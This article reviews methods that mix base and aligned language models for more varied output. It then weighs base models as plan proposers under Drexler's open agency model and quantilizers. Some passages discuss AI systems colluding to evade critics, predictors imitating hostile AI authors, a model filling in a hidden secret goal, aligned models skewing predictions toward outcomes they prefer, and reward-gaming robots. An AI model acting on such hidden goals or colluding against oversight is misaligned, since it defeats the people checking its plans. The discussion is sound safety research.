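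The base model's uncertainty helps predict where it and the aligned model disagree. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) looked at positions where the base model gave its most probable token a probability below 0.5. These made up 11% of the text but included more than 80% of the positions where the aligned model's choice fell outside the base model's top three.

In Fei and colleagues' method, a large base model writes the answer, and a small aligned model supplies a word whenever the base model is unsure. On 11 benchmarks, the 70B Llama 2 base model averaged 33.8 and the 7B chat model averaged 42.5. Together they averaged 57.9, slightly more than the 70B chat model's 56.7. With Gemma 2, the combination averaged 70.3, below the large aligned model's 74.4. These tests show that mixing can produce good answers, but they don't show that it produces varied ones, because Fei and colleagues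 always took the most probable token.

Lin and colleagues also tried using base models alone. With a system prompt and three polished example answers, strong base models such as Mistral 7B matched or beat their aligned versions. This would cost less to run than any pipeline, but it may reduce variety because the examples all imitate an assistant. In the metaphor experiments by Fortier and colleagues, an assistant-style opening was enough to make base models repetitive.

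### Choosing a model for each word

Wang and colleagues use the same signal in the opposite direction. Their method, BACo (Base-Aligned Model Collaboration), hands the uncertain positions to the base model, because several continuations are plausible there. The best version works as follows:

1. The aligned model writes the first token.
2. After each complete word, a program called the router looks at the aligned model's most probable next token. If that is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it.
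3. Otherwise the router looks at the base model. The base model writes the next word if

$$\max_{y} P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x, y_{<t}) < \gamma$$

and the aligned model writes it if not.

4. The answer can end only where the aligned model ranks the end marker first.

Raising the threshold $\gamma$ shifts more of the output from the aligned model to the base model, which produces none of it at 0 and nearly all of it at 1. An appendix to the paper states the combined rule differently, so that the base model would produce every ordinary word. This is probably a mistake, because the threshold would then have almost no effect.

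Here is an invented example with $\gamma = 0.4$:

| Text so far | Aligned model's first choice | Base model's highest probability | Writer | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Visit | Not checked | Aligned | Visit |
| Visit | Yellowstone | 0.15 | Base | Maine |
| Visit Maine | in | 0.30 | Base | to |
| Visit Maine to | see | 0.12 | Base | rake |
| Visit Maine to rake | wild | 0.35 | Base | wild |
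| Visit Maine to rake wild | blueberries | 0.90 | Aligned | blueberries |
| Visit Maine to rake wild blueberries | full stop | Not checked | Aligned | full stop |

The base model generated the place and the activity, and the aligned model finished the sentence. The router switches models only between words, so if "blueberries" is two tokens, the same model generates both.

In a pilot, Wang and colleagues drew ten answers to each of several open-ended chat requests. The Llama 3 8B base model's answers fell into 8.13 clusters of meaning on average, compared with 2.58 for the aligned version. A reward model scored the base answers at 1.28 and the aligned ones at 7.62. Wang and colleagues describe this as 5.95 times higher quality, but the ratio means little because reward scores have no natural zero.

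Many of the base model's clusters were probably junk. When asked to name one reputed job, it wrote exam questions and a story about a film actress. It had only a plain template, so one of the document-style prompts described earlier might have worked much better. In ten tries, the aligned model named only data scientist and pilot. BACo's twenty printed answers include a doctor, a police officer, an art conservator and a cook in a Michelin-starred restaurant, but two of the twenty broke down into leftover web text, such as "Click here for more information".

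### How BACo compares with simpler mixtures

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues varied each method's dial, which is temperature for a single model and the threshold for BACo, and plotted variety against quality. "Coverage" is the area under the resulting curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Dominance" is a method's share of the best trade-offs that any method reached. These are averages over three tasks and 22 pairs of measures:

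| Method | Coverage | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.098 | 14.3% |
| Aligned model | 0.186 | 39.0% |
| Nudging | 0.261 | 9.6% |
| BACo | 0.403 | 32.7% |

The aligned model has the highest dominance overall because the long, messy text it produces at high temperatures scores well on measures of wording. On measures of meaning, BACo leads by 40.5% to 29.2%.

The advantage is less clear with the Olmo 2 model family, where nudging had a coverage of 0.281 and BACo only 0.236, although BACo's dominance was far higher. On NoveltyBench, a set of short open-ended requests, a router that switched at random had nearly the same coverage as the best routing rule (0.451 against 0.474). A router that used another model to judge whether the next word had room to vary reached only 0.278. Random switching did much worse, however, on semantic entropy, one of the measures of meaning.

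An even simpler mixture takes half the answers from each model and pools them. On NoveltyBench, this pool supplied 3.6% of the best trade-offs, compared with 14.3% for BACo's best router and 47.9% for all of BACo's routers together. The pool is the closest the study comes to testing a two-stage pipeline, but the base model's half went in without filtering or rewriting. BACo also had more chances to produce a good trade-off, because it had a range of thresholds while the pool seems to have had a single setting.

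The paper's control experiment gives better evidence that the base model matters. When Wang and colleagues ran the same router with two aligned Llama models, coverage fell from 0.474 to 0.014. In *BARE*, by contrast, the second pass contributed more than the base drafts did. The control used only one pair of aligned models, though, and a less similar pair might do better.

Four computer science students then compared BACo with the aligned model on 20 prompts from each of two datasets, with three answers per method:

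| | NoveltyBench | WildChat (real chat requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality from 1 to 5, aligned / BACo | 2.83 / 4.04 | 3.44 / 3.83 |
| BACo judged more diverse | 79.0% | 63.9% |
| BACo judged more diverse in content | 77.1% | 58.4% |
| BACo had the most creative answer | 79.6% | 61.8% |

These ratings are less favorable to BACo than they look. The researchers first adjusted both methods to have similar automatic quality scores, which seems to have meant raising the aligned model's temperature. The aligned answers printed in the paper used a temperature of 1.45, and two of the three turn into gibberish. The researchers also told raters that if one group contained too much gibberish to judge, they should pick the other as more diverse. The ratings therefore show that BACo is a better source of variety than a high temperature, but not that its answers are as good as an aligned model's at normal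 settings.

The result was more modest with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. At similar quality, 15% of BACo's output fell in the range the paper treats as genuinely diverse, compared with 8% for the better of two sampling methods.

### BACo's failures and costs

At high thresholds, BACo's answers often stop too early. In one example, the base model began a joke with "Here's one for ya." and the answer ended there. A program can detect most of these answers by their length and regenerate them, which takes little extra computation. Wang and colleagues also found that the base model contributes most near the start of an answer and less as the text grows. This suits stories, because the opening leaves the most room for choice, but it could make the later entries in a list more conventional.

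On one A100 graphics card, an answer took 22.9 seconds with BACo and 9.8 seconds with the aligned model alone. Memory use roughly doubled, because both models have to be loaded. The paper suggests several ways to speed this up but doesn't test them.

BACo's router uses only probabilities and punctuation, so it cannot check whether an answer is accurate or safe. This limits the claim in Wang and colleagues' plain-language summary for ICML 2026 that the aligned model takes over where accuracy and fluency matter. In the invented example, the base model could have written "drink" instead of "rake" and gone on to recommend untreated stream water. Wang and colleagues warn that more variety could mean more harmful output, and they advise adding standard content filtering or moderation. BACo therefore needs a second stage too, though that stage should have fewer bad answers to remove.

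### Switching every fifty tokens

Switch Generation, a method from Feng and colleagues, uses longer turns of up to 50 tokens. A base model, its SFT version and its fully aligned version take turns writing. A separate language model, the switcher, reads the request and the text so far and picks which model writes next. The aligned model always takes the first and last turns.

To train the switcher, the researchers first let randomly chosen models write part of an answer. Each of the three models then wrote one possible next segment, and the researchers completed each version 32 times by switching randomly among the models. The model whose segment led to the best average score became the correct choice for that example. With 10,000 examples, each task takes 960,000 completions, so a builder would need a reliable automatic score and a lot of computing power.

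Feng and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets with 8B Tulu 3 models. It had the best result on 13 of them and improved on other ways of combining the models by 12.9% on average. These are some of the scores with a switcher trained for each task:

| Dataset | Base | SFT | Aligned | Switch Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 27.2 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 59.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 10.4 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 39.2 |
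| Variety of movie reviews | 13.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 17.4 |
| Poems | 24.6 | 49.5 | 77.7 | 70.3 |
| Random numbers (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Accuracy rose even though the base model was by far the weakest on both question sets. Across three datasets, the combination solved 10.7% of problems that none of the models solved alone, and failed on 8.2% that at least one of them had solved. On variety, it made a large gain on movie reviews, made none on random numbers, and scored lower than the aligned model on poems. These results fit the training method, which rewards the switcher for variety only when the score measures variety.

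Safety is a concern because the base model writes whole stretches of text. Scores on CocoNot, the refusal test described earlier, depended heavily on how the models were combined. Merging their token predictions resulted in a score of 16.7, almost as low as the base model's 11.9, while averaging their weights resulted in 66.0, slightly above the best single model.

Running three models and a switcher takes about four times the computing of one model. After fine-tuning on the combined system's answers, the aligned model alone kept 57.5% of the gains and took a quarter of the computing to run. A developer could do the same with the output of a two-stage pipeline, although the aligned model would have to learn variety from examples, and SFT often reduces variety.

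### Merging the models into one

Instead of running two models, a pipeline can save compute by running one built from parts of both. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) combined the lower layers of an aligned model with the upper layers of its base model. This requires no training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than either original.

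They tried every possible split for 7B versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. As the share of aligned layers grew, variety in meaning generally fell from the base model's level towards the aligned model's. With Llama 2, the merged models offered clearly better trade-offs than either original model at a higher temperature. With Qwen 2.5, the merged models did no better on meaning than the base model with its temperature adjusted.

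Sumita and colleagues measured quality only for translation and summaries, where users need little variety. They also gave the aligned models prompts without the usual chat format, which probably explains why the aligned Qwen model scored below its base model. They warn that a merged model may lose some of its safety behavior because its upper layers come from the base model.

Conformative decoding keeps the models separate and combines their next-token probabilities. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), the aligned model limits which tokens are allowed, and the method shifts their probabilities towards the base model's. This resembles filtering single tokens instead of finished drafts. *Mind the Gap* describes the gains in variety as significant but modest, and one measure of variety in wording fell for Llama 3.1 8B.

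### Asking an aligned model for several answers

An aligned model may be able to give many good answers even if it keeps giving the same one. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute the repetition to raters' preference for familiar text. They found that in 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, the raters still tended to judge the more predictable answer more helpful.

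They model this by adding $\alpha \log p(y)$ to the reward, where $p(y)$ is the base model's probability for the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Under perfect RLHF training from that base model, two equally good answers then have the odds

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \left(\frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)}\right)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the base model. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1.

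This bias has the same effect as a lower temperature, so raising the temperature should reverse it. But when West and Potts raised the temperature for random number generation, the aligned models still chose less evenly than the base model, so the bias, though real, can't be the whole explanation.

The remedy is to ask for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most typical reply is a particular joke when the user requests one joke, but a varied set when the user requests a distribution. The user can also ask for answers with probabilities below a limit such as 0.10, and lowering that limit increases the variety.

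On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with a base model, Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 45.4% on a scale where 100% means completely unrelated poems. The Tulu model made from that base model scored 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO when asked for one poem at a time. With verbalized sampling, it scored about 30% after DPO, or two thirds of the base model's figure. The measure ignores quality, so some of the base model's extra variety may be junk.

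Much of the benefit comes simply from asking for a list. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list gave almost as much variety as asking for a list with probabilities. For poems and stories, most of the added variety came from the probabilities. Asking for several answers at once lowered quality somewhat, mostly in smaller models. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1, are now well behind the best available, so current models might do better.

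Verbalized sampling also improved training data, which *BARE* was designed to produce. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths problems, Qwen3-32B solved them, and the researchers trained three smaller Qwen models on the results. Average accuracy was 32.8% before training. Training on problems written one at a time lowered it to 30.6%, while problems written as plain lists raised it to 34.3% and verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%. Asking for further batches in the same conversation raised it to 37.5%. Nobody seems to have tested these prompts against *BARE* on the same task.

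A later test was less favorable to verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many correct answers and measured how many of those answers each prompt produced in 100 tries. With GPT-4o, a prompt asking for all the answers covered 92.8%, while the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. With an 8B Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Part of the gap seems to come from the verbalized sampling prompt putting its request in the system prompt, because a plain list request did even worse there. The questions had short factual answers, so the result is weak evidence about poems or stories.

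Ordinary software can also sample from the probabilities a model states. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) treats describing a distribution and sampling from it as separate abilities. Zhang and colleagues had a program do the sampling when they simulated people whom a chatbot was asking for a donation. At each turn, the model wrote five possible replies with their probabilities, and the program picked one accordingly. The simulated donations were closer to real ones than those from direct prompting.

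### Training an aligned model to vary

Developers can also change the training that causes the repetition. As Sumita and colleagues describe it, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) uses answers that add variety as the preferred examples and answers that don't as the rejected ones. If many good drafts suggest Yellowstone and one suggests a canoe trip, the canoe trip becomes the preferred answer. Another method, by Chung and others, keeps the usual pairs but weights them in training according to how much the answers differ in meaning.

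Newer methods let the user control the variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special "mode" tokens, so that changing the token in the prompt changes the kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026) also trains a model to vary on demand, then uses that variety in reinforcement learning for maths and code. The paper found that starting from this model preserved more variety during training than starting from a standard SFT model. If such methods work, developers would not have to settle for a model like RL-Zero, which kept most of its base model's variety but improved little on its quality.

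More variety isn't always better. In a survey simulation, for example, the answers should be as varied as those of real people, but no more so. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) presents fine-tuning as a remedy for both too little variety and too much. A base model's raw output can be too varied, and filtering for quality alone wouldn't correct that.

Once trained, such a model costs no more per answer than any other. But training it requires access to the weights, and Wang and colleagues caution that changing a model's output this way can make it less safe and less helpful.

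### Choosing between the methods

No study has tested all these methods on one task, so the variety figures in this table cannot be compared with each other. The costs are rough estimates.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per usable answer | Variety gained | Inspection before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base drafts, then a filter | A base model and any aligned model | About 3 drafts and 3 checks if 30% pass, 30 of each if 3% pass | Up to the base model's own, if the filter is fair | Built in |
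| Base drafts, then a rewrite | A base model and any aligned model | One draft and one rewrite, more if a later check rejects some | In *BARE*, maths problems had a similarity of about 0.30, against 0.42 for an aligned model | Possible, and the draft shows what changed |
| BACo | Both models side by side, with the base model's token probabilities | 2.3 times the time of an aligned answer | Coverage of 0.40, against 0.19 for an aligned model | Possible if the program holds back each finished answer |
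| Switch Generation | Three versions of a model and a trained switcher | About four times one model | Large on movie reviews, none on random numbers | Same as BACo |
| Layer merging | The weights of both models | One ordinary answer | Usually between the two models | Same as BACo |
| Conformative decoding | Token probabilities from both models | Two models at every token | Modest | Same as BACo |
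| Lists and verbalized sampling | Ordinary chat access | About one ordinary answer, or less | 1.6 to 2.1 times direct prompting with probabilities | Easy, since candidates arrive together |
| Training for variety | The model's weights and a training budget | One ordinary answer, after training | Depends on the method | Same as any single model |

A builder can add a check to any of these methods, not only to two-stage pipelines. A pipeline with a rewrite also keeps a record of the original draft. If the refiner turns a pie-ranking tour into a generic family outing, the builder can compare the two versions and see what was lost. BACo and merged models produce no earlier version to compare with the answer.

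Choosing between mixing and prompting is harder, partly because researchers have tested them on different models. Wang and colleagues included a method that keeps asking for another answer in the same conversation, and it supplied only 1.1% of the best trade-offs on NoveltyBench. But they used 8B models, and Zhang and colleagues found that small models gain the least from such prompts. For anyone with access to a strong aligned model, it therefore makes sense to ask for a list of answers first, with and without probabilities. This needs no special access, and an afternoon is enough to see whether the answers repeat.

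If they do, mixing may work better as the first stage of a pipeline than as a replacement for one. Suppose 30% of a base model's drafts and 90% of BACo's pass a filter. The 90% is the share of usable answers in BACo's list of reputed jobs. The base model then needs 3.3 drafts and as many checks per accepted answer. BACo needs only 1.1 of each, though its 1.1 drafts take as long as 2.6 ordinary ones. BACo would be cheaper, especially with an expensive judge, as long as its drafts contained as many different ideas as the base model's. If a well-chosen prompt got 60% of base drafts through the filter, the base model would need only 1.7 drafts and 1.7 checks, and most of BACo's advantage would disappear.

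## Using a base model to propose plans

Some writers on AI safety want AI systems to propose many plans and people to choose among them. A base model suits the role of proposer in some ways, since its drafts vary and it seems to have no preference about which one people pick. Choosing from its ordinary output also limits the expected harm, as long as its plans are rarely disastrous. But there is hardly any evidence that base models write plans that would work, and even varied plans can all fail for the same reason.

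### The open agency model

Eric Drexler proposed the open agency model as an alternative to a single AI agent that makes and carries out its own plans. In his model, people prompt generative models with goals, and the models return many different plans, most of which go unused. Other systems compare and criticise the plans. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a budget and a schedule, while monitors report on the results so that people can revise it. In his later article *Role Architectures*, people choose among the options, and AI systems help them evaluate and understand those options.

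Drexler's open agency model is meant for large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, but his everyday example is travel planning, where the only action is making reservations. The summer trip pipeline would be a small open agency if a person picked from the list and a program made the booking.

Drexler says the proposers should produce varied plans, take their goals from the prompt, and write the plans out so that critics and people can read them. He suggests rejecting poorly explained plans, which would count against a base model's rough drafts. A refiner could add the missing explanation, but it might invent reasons that had nothing to do with the draft.

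Eric Drexler doesn't say that a base model should propose the plans. His model describes roles, and he allows one highly capable system to fill any or all of them. *Role Architectures* argues that base models have no preferences about the world, but it also lists RLHF among the ways to fit a model to a role. His later overview, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, calls for competing generative models without specifying what kind. Using a base model is therefore an inference from his argument. A reader's comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a short introduction to a method of choosing plans, more explicitly suggests using a base model, before any reinforcement learning, as the source of the options.

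### Choosing from the top of an ordinary distribution

Suppose a town wants a plan to reduce flooding, and a judge scores each draft by how much it would lower the water in the town. The highest-scoring plan might send the river into the next town, because the score doesn't count damage there. The harder a system searches for the best score, the more likely it is to find such a plan.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a remedy while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. A quantilizer, as described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, sorts them by expected score, and picks at random from the top share $q$.

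Let $D(a)$ be the ordinary probability of plan $a$, and let $c(a)$ be the harm that the score ignores, which is never negative. Within the top share, the quantilizer divides each plan's probability by $q$, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Plans below the cutoff get zero, and a plan right on the cutoff gets whatever probability is left. No plan therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before:

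$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and summing over all plans gives the limit on expected harm:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

The limit holds however bad the judge is, because the proof doesn't depend on the scores. At $q = 1\%$, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of an ordinary plan.

In the flood example, suppose one draft in a million diverts the river, at a cost of \$10 billion to the neighbours, and the rest each do an average of \$2,000 of damage that the score doesn't count. A draft picked at random then has an expected cost of about \$12,000, of which \$10,000 comes from the diversion. If the judge ranks the diversion first, a maximiser, which always takes the top-scoring draft, does \$10 billion of damage. A 1% quantilizer picks the diversion one time in 10,000, so its expected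 cost is at most \$1.2 million, which is far less than the maximiser's but up to 100 times that of picking a draft at random.

Taylor also showed that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

### Best-of-n, filters and refiners

Nobody can list every plan a base model might write, but a program can draw $n$ plans, rank them and pick one of the best $m$ at random. The expected harm of the pick is the average harm of those $m$ plans. Their total harm can't exceed the total for all $n$, so

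$$\mathbb{E}[c(\text{pick})] \le \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(a_i)\Big] = \frac{n}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

Picking from the best ten of 1,000 gives a factor of 100, the same as a 1% quantilizer. Best-of-n is the case where $m = 1$, so its factor is $n$. Another comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* calls best-of-n almost as good as a quantilizer, and the two do select the very top plans at similar rates. The best of 100 draws comes from the top 0.1% of the base model's plans 9.5% of the time, compared with 10% for a 1% quantilizer.

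By the same reasoning, a person who picks one of forty drafts, whatever their motive, can raise the expected harm at most fortyfold. A filter that accepts a share $Z$ of drafts can raise it at most by a factor of $1/Z$, or about 3.3 if it accepts 30%. This is another reason to prefer a modest pass mark to a strict ranking.

Rewriting a plan removes the guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a method's possible harm has no limit if it can choose even one action that never occurs in the ordinary distribution. A refiner or a person editing a draft can write such a plan. A base model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a limit may technically exist, but a limit of a trillion times the ordinary harm would be useless.

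Adding a penalty for unusual plans to the score doesn't restore the guarantee either. *When to use quantilization* points out that a system maximising such a mixed score still tends to choose one plan, and that plan may contain all the hidden harm.

### When the ordinary distribution includes a catastrophe

These limits are multiples of the base model's own expected harm, so they help only if that harm is low. The table shows the chance of ending up with a catastrophic plan in the worst case, where the judge ranks catastrophic plans above all others:

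| Share of drafts that are catastrophic | 1% quantilizer | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 63% |

A base model is a doubtful source of ordinary plans in this sense. MIRI's example of a suitable distribution weights actions by how likely a person is to perform them, while a base model learns how often people write about them. Very few people flood a neighbouring town, but many thrillers include a similar plan. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* makes a similar objection about fiction in the training data. A prompt that looks like a council engineer's report should produce fewer such plans than an open-ended one, but how many fewer would have to be measured.

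Reading drafts isn't a practical way to measure how often they contain a rare disaster. Showing that the rate is probably below one in a million would take about three million drafts without the disaster, read by people who would recognise it from the text.

Repetition adds to the risk. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a catastrophic plan at each decision has a 9.5% chance of picking at least one in 1,000 decisions. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Repetition also complicates Drexler's advice to proceed in small steps. If a 1% quantilizer chooses each of ten steps separately, a particular sequence of steps can become up to $100^{10}$ times as likely as under the base model. It is safer to choose a whole plan once and review each step as it happens, with the option to stop.

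The guarantee also assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only be bad. Carey relaxes this assumption. Let $k$ be the average net hidden harm of ordinary plans, and $b$ the largest hidden benefit any plan can have. At $q = 1\%$, the limit on expected hidden harm becomes

$$100k + 99b$$

Suppose that, as a hidden side effect, some of the town's flood plans restore a wetland and others poison one. The benefits and harms may cancel out across all the drafts, so that $k$ looks small. But if the judge happens to favor the plans that poison wetlands, selection keeps the harms without the benefits that offset them. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only picking a draft at random has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* considers this the right assumption for fully general, autonomous tasks, and leaves open whether a weaker assumption would hold for any important real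 task.

Carey tested the idea on three simple games in which the system received a misleading score. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. Reinforcement learning on the misleading score went wrong in all three games, for example by making the robot lean until it fell over. Quantilizers that imitated only the higher-scoring human attempts did better than reinforcement learning in every game. Compared with imitating all the human attempts, the 1% quantilizer did clearly better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. The tests used small networks and no language models. They show that selection can limit the damage from a bad score, but they give little reason to expect better plans.

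### Whether a predictor has a stake in the plan

The other argument for a base model is that it has no motive to slant its proposals. An AI system that wants something could make every option serve its purpose, and people would then gain little by choosing. According to *Role Architectures*, pretraining doesn't give a model such a motive, because it rewards accurate prediction of whatever text comes up and doesn't favor one state of the world over another. The article contrasts this with RLHF, which could create strong preferences.

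Marks and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign one task for heads and another for tails, cut off just before the result. In one version, heads meant a dice probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, the aligned model consistently favored the result that led to the task it preferred, while the base model it came from typically stayed near 50%.

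The aligned model's bias was harmless in this experiment, and arguably welcome. It matters for planning because the model's preferences affected its prediction of a fact about the world, the result of a coin flip. Plans depend on predictions too, such as whether the council will approve a wall or whether residents will agree to move. A model that leans towards outcomes it prefers could write plans that are too optimistic in the same places every time. However, the experiment didn't test plans, and it covered only one model from one developer.

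Even if a base model has no stake in a plan, it can write as someone who does. A flood plan written in the voice of a construction firm, for example, will probably favor large construction projects. *Role Architectures* acknowledges that base models can take on deceptive or power-seeking characters as easily as helpful ones. It calls current models a worst case in this respect because their training data includes so many stories about AI systems that try to take over the world.

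If a base model wrote each draft as a different imagined author, the drafts would at least reflect different interests. One might favor the builders and another the farmers upstream, and a reader could use each to question the other. An aligned model has one main character, so its slant is likely to appear in all forty drafts. Naming an author in the base model's prompt removes this advantage, since every draft then reflects the same interests.

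A model may also continue a story that has a bad ending none of its characters intends, a possibility Marks and colleagues discuss. Plans in novels often have flaws because the plot needs them. If a prompt reads like fiction, a base model may well include such a flaw in its plan without pointing it out.

### Predicting text by other AI systems

A more unusual objection is that the imagined author may be an AI system. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, examines how people might use a powerful predictor to get plans for reducing the risks of AI. To get a better plan than people usually write, the user has to describe a less likely document, such as a report on a scheme that worked unusually well. The paper argues that every such request adds risk, because the model has to predict text from a less ordinary world, where a capable and hostile AI system might have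 written the document.

Some invented numbers show how quickly the likely author can change. Suppose AI systems write 10% of flood plans, and an AI-written plan is 20 times as likely as a human one to be outstanding. The share of outstanding plans that AI systems wrote is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 20}{0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 1} = 0.69$$

A base model prompted for an outstanding plan is therefore more likely than not to imitate an AI system's plan. Selecting the top drafts can have the same effect, up to the factor of $1/q$. Most AI-written plans would be harmless, and an imitation is only as clever as the model that produces it. The concern therefore applies mainly to much stronger predictors than the paper's readers had in 2023.

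A prompt that asks a base model for plans should avoid any hint that an AI system is the author. Such a hint may lead the model to imitate AI characters from its training text. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier chatbots seems to influence the characters that newer models play. When they began a private thought for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They think it very unlikely that the model's alignment training encouraged this goal, and more likely that it came from pretraining. Claude Opus 4 is an aligned model, but a base model learns from the same kind of text.

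Users' choices can also put selection pressure on a model without preferences. *Role Architectures* compares this to crop breeding, which has given us tobacco as well as corn. If a builder keeps the prompts and checkpoints whose plans people pick most often, the pipeline will drift towards plans that sound good. The builder can reduce this drift by judging proposers on how their plans turned out, though the results of large projects may take years to appear.

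The pure-predictor argument suggests that a base model probably doesn't push all its plans towards one goal of its own. Individual plans can still serve someone's goal, so critics need to check whose interests each plan favors.

### Whether base models can plan

A base model with no stake in its plans is useful as a proposer only if some of those plans would work. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi et al., 2024) found that models trained with RLHF are worse than base models at predicting arbitrary text. It suggests that aligned models keep long answers coherent by building them around phrases that recur across many answers to the same prompt. If so, some of the sameness that a pipeline tries to avoid may help produce that coherence, which matters more for a twenty-step plan than for a four-line poem.

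Nobody seems to have published a test of how many long practical plans or research proposals written by base models are sound, as judged by experts or by results. The nearest evidence comes from shorter tasks and is mixed, though it suggests that base models are better at thinking of something to do than at getting the details right. Base models eventually solved maths problems that their trained versions missed, but a program could check those answers. GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks than at solving them, and very few of the base model's unedited drafts at Ericsson passed the filter.

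One bad step can ruin a plan because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. If every step has a 95% chance of being sound, a plan with 20 steps has a 36% chance of having no bad step. At 85% per step, the chance is 4%. A story can still work with one weak paragraph, and a reader can check a maths problem in a minute, but a flood wall with one wrong height may fail years later. Success with stories and maths problems is therefore weak evidence of how many varied plans would be workable.

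One sensible option is to have the base model briefly describe each approach and an aligned model work out the steps. The base model would then supply only the part where variety helps most, and aligned models already write more varied texts when they start from different outlines. However, the quantilizer's guarantee would be lost, because the aligned model would write most of the final plan. That loss hardly matters for a summer trip, but if a plan could do serious harm, the builder would be relying on the critics and the people who choose the plan.

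### Different plans with the same mistake

A plan with sound steps can still rest on a false assumption. Suppose the drafts for the town include a wall, a reservoir upstream, a deeper channel and a plan to move the lowest houses uphill. An embedding model would place them far apart, and an expert might approve each one. But if the water rises through old storm drains, the first three will do little, and the fourth may move the wrong houses.

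Suppose each of ten plans has a 30% chance of working. If their chances are independent, at least one works 97% of the time. Now suppose that all ten need the same assumption to be true, that it has a 60% chance of being true, and that each plan then works half the time. Each plan still has a 30% chance, but the chance that at least one works is

$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.5^{10}) \approx 0.60$$

A hundred plans would do no better. The usual measures of variety can't distinguish the two cases.

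Base models are prone to repeating the same assumption across plans because a popular belief appears in the writing of many otherwise different authors. The prompt can also introduce the assumption. A heading such as "Ten ways to keep the river out" implies that the floodwater comes from the river. "Why Millbrook floods, and what to do about it" leaves the cause open, so some drafts may name the drains instead.

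*Framework for a Hypercapable World* expects rival proposers, critics and monitors to prevent AI systems from colluding. Rivalry helps less when proposers and critics share a false belief. To help find such beliefs, a builder could have an aligned model list what must be true for each plan to work, then count the different assumptions as well as the different plans. People could check the most common assumptions before anyone spends money. In Millbrook, that might mean sending someone out in the next storm to see where the water comes from.
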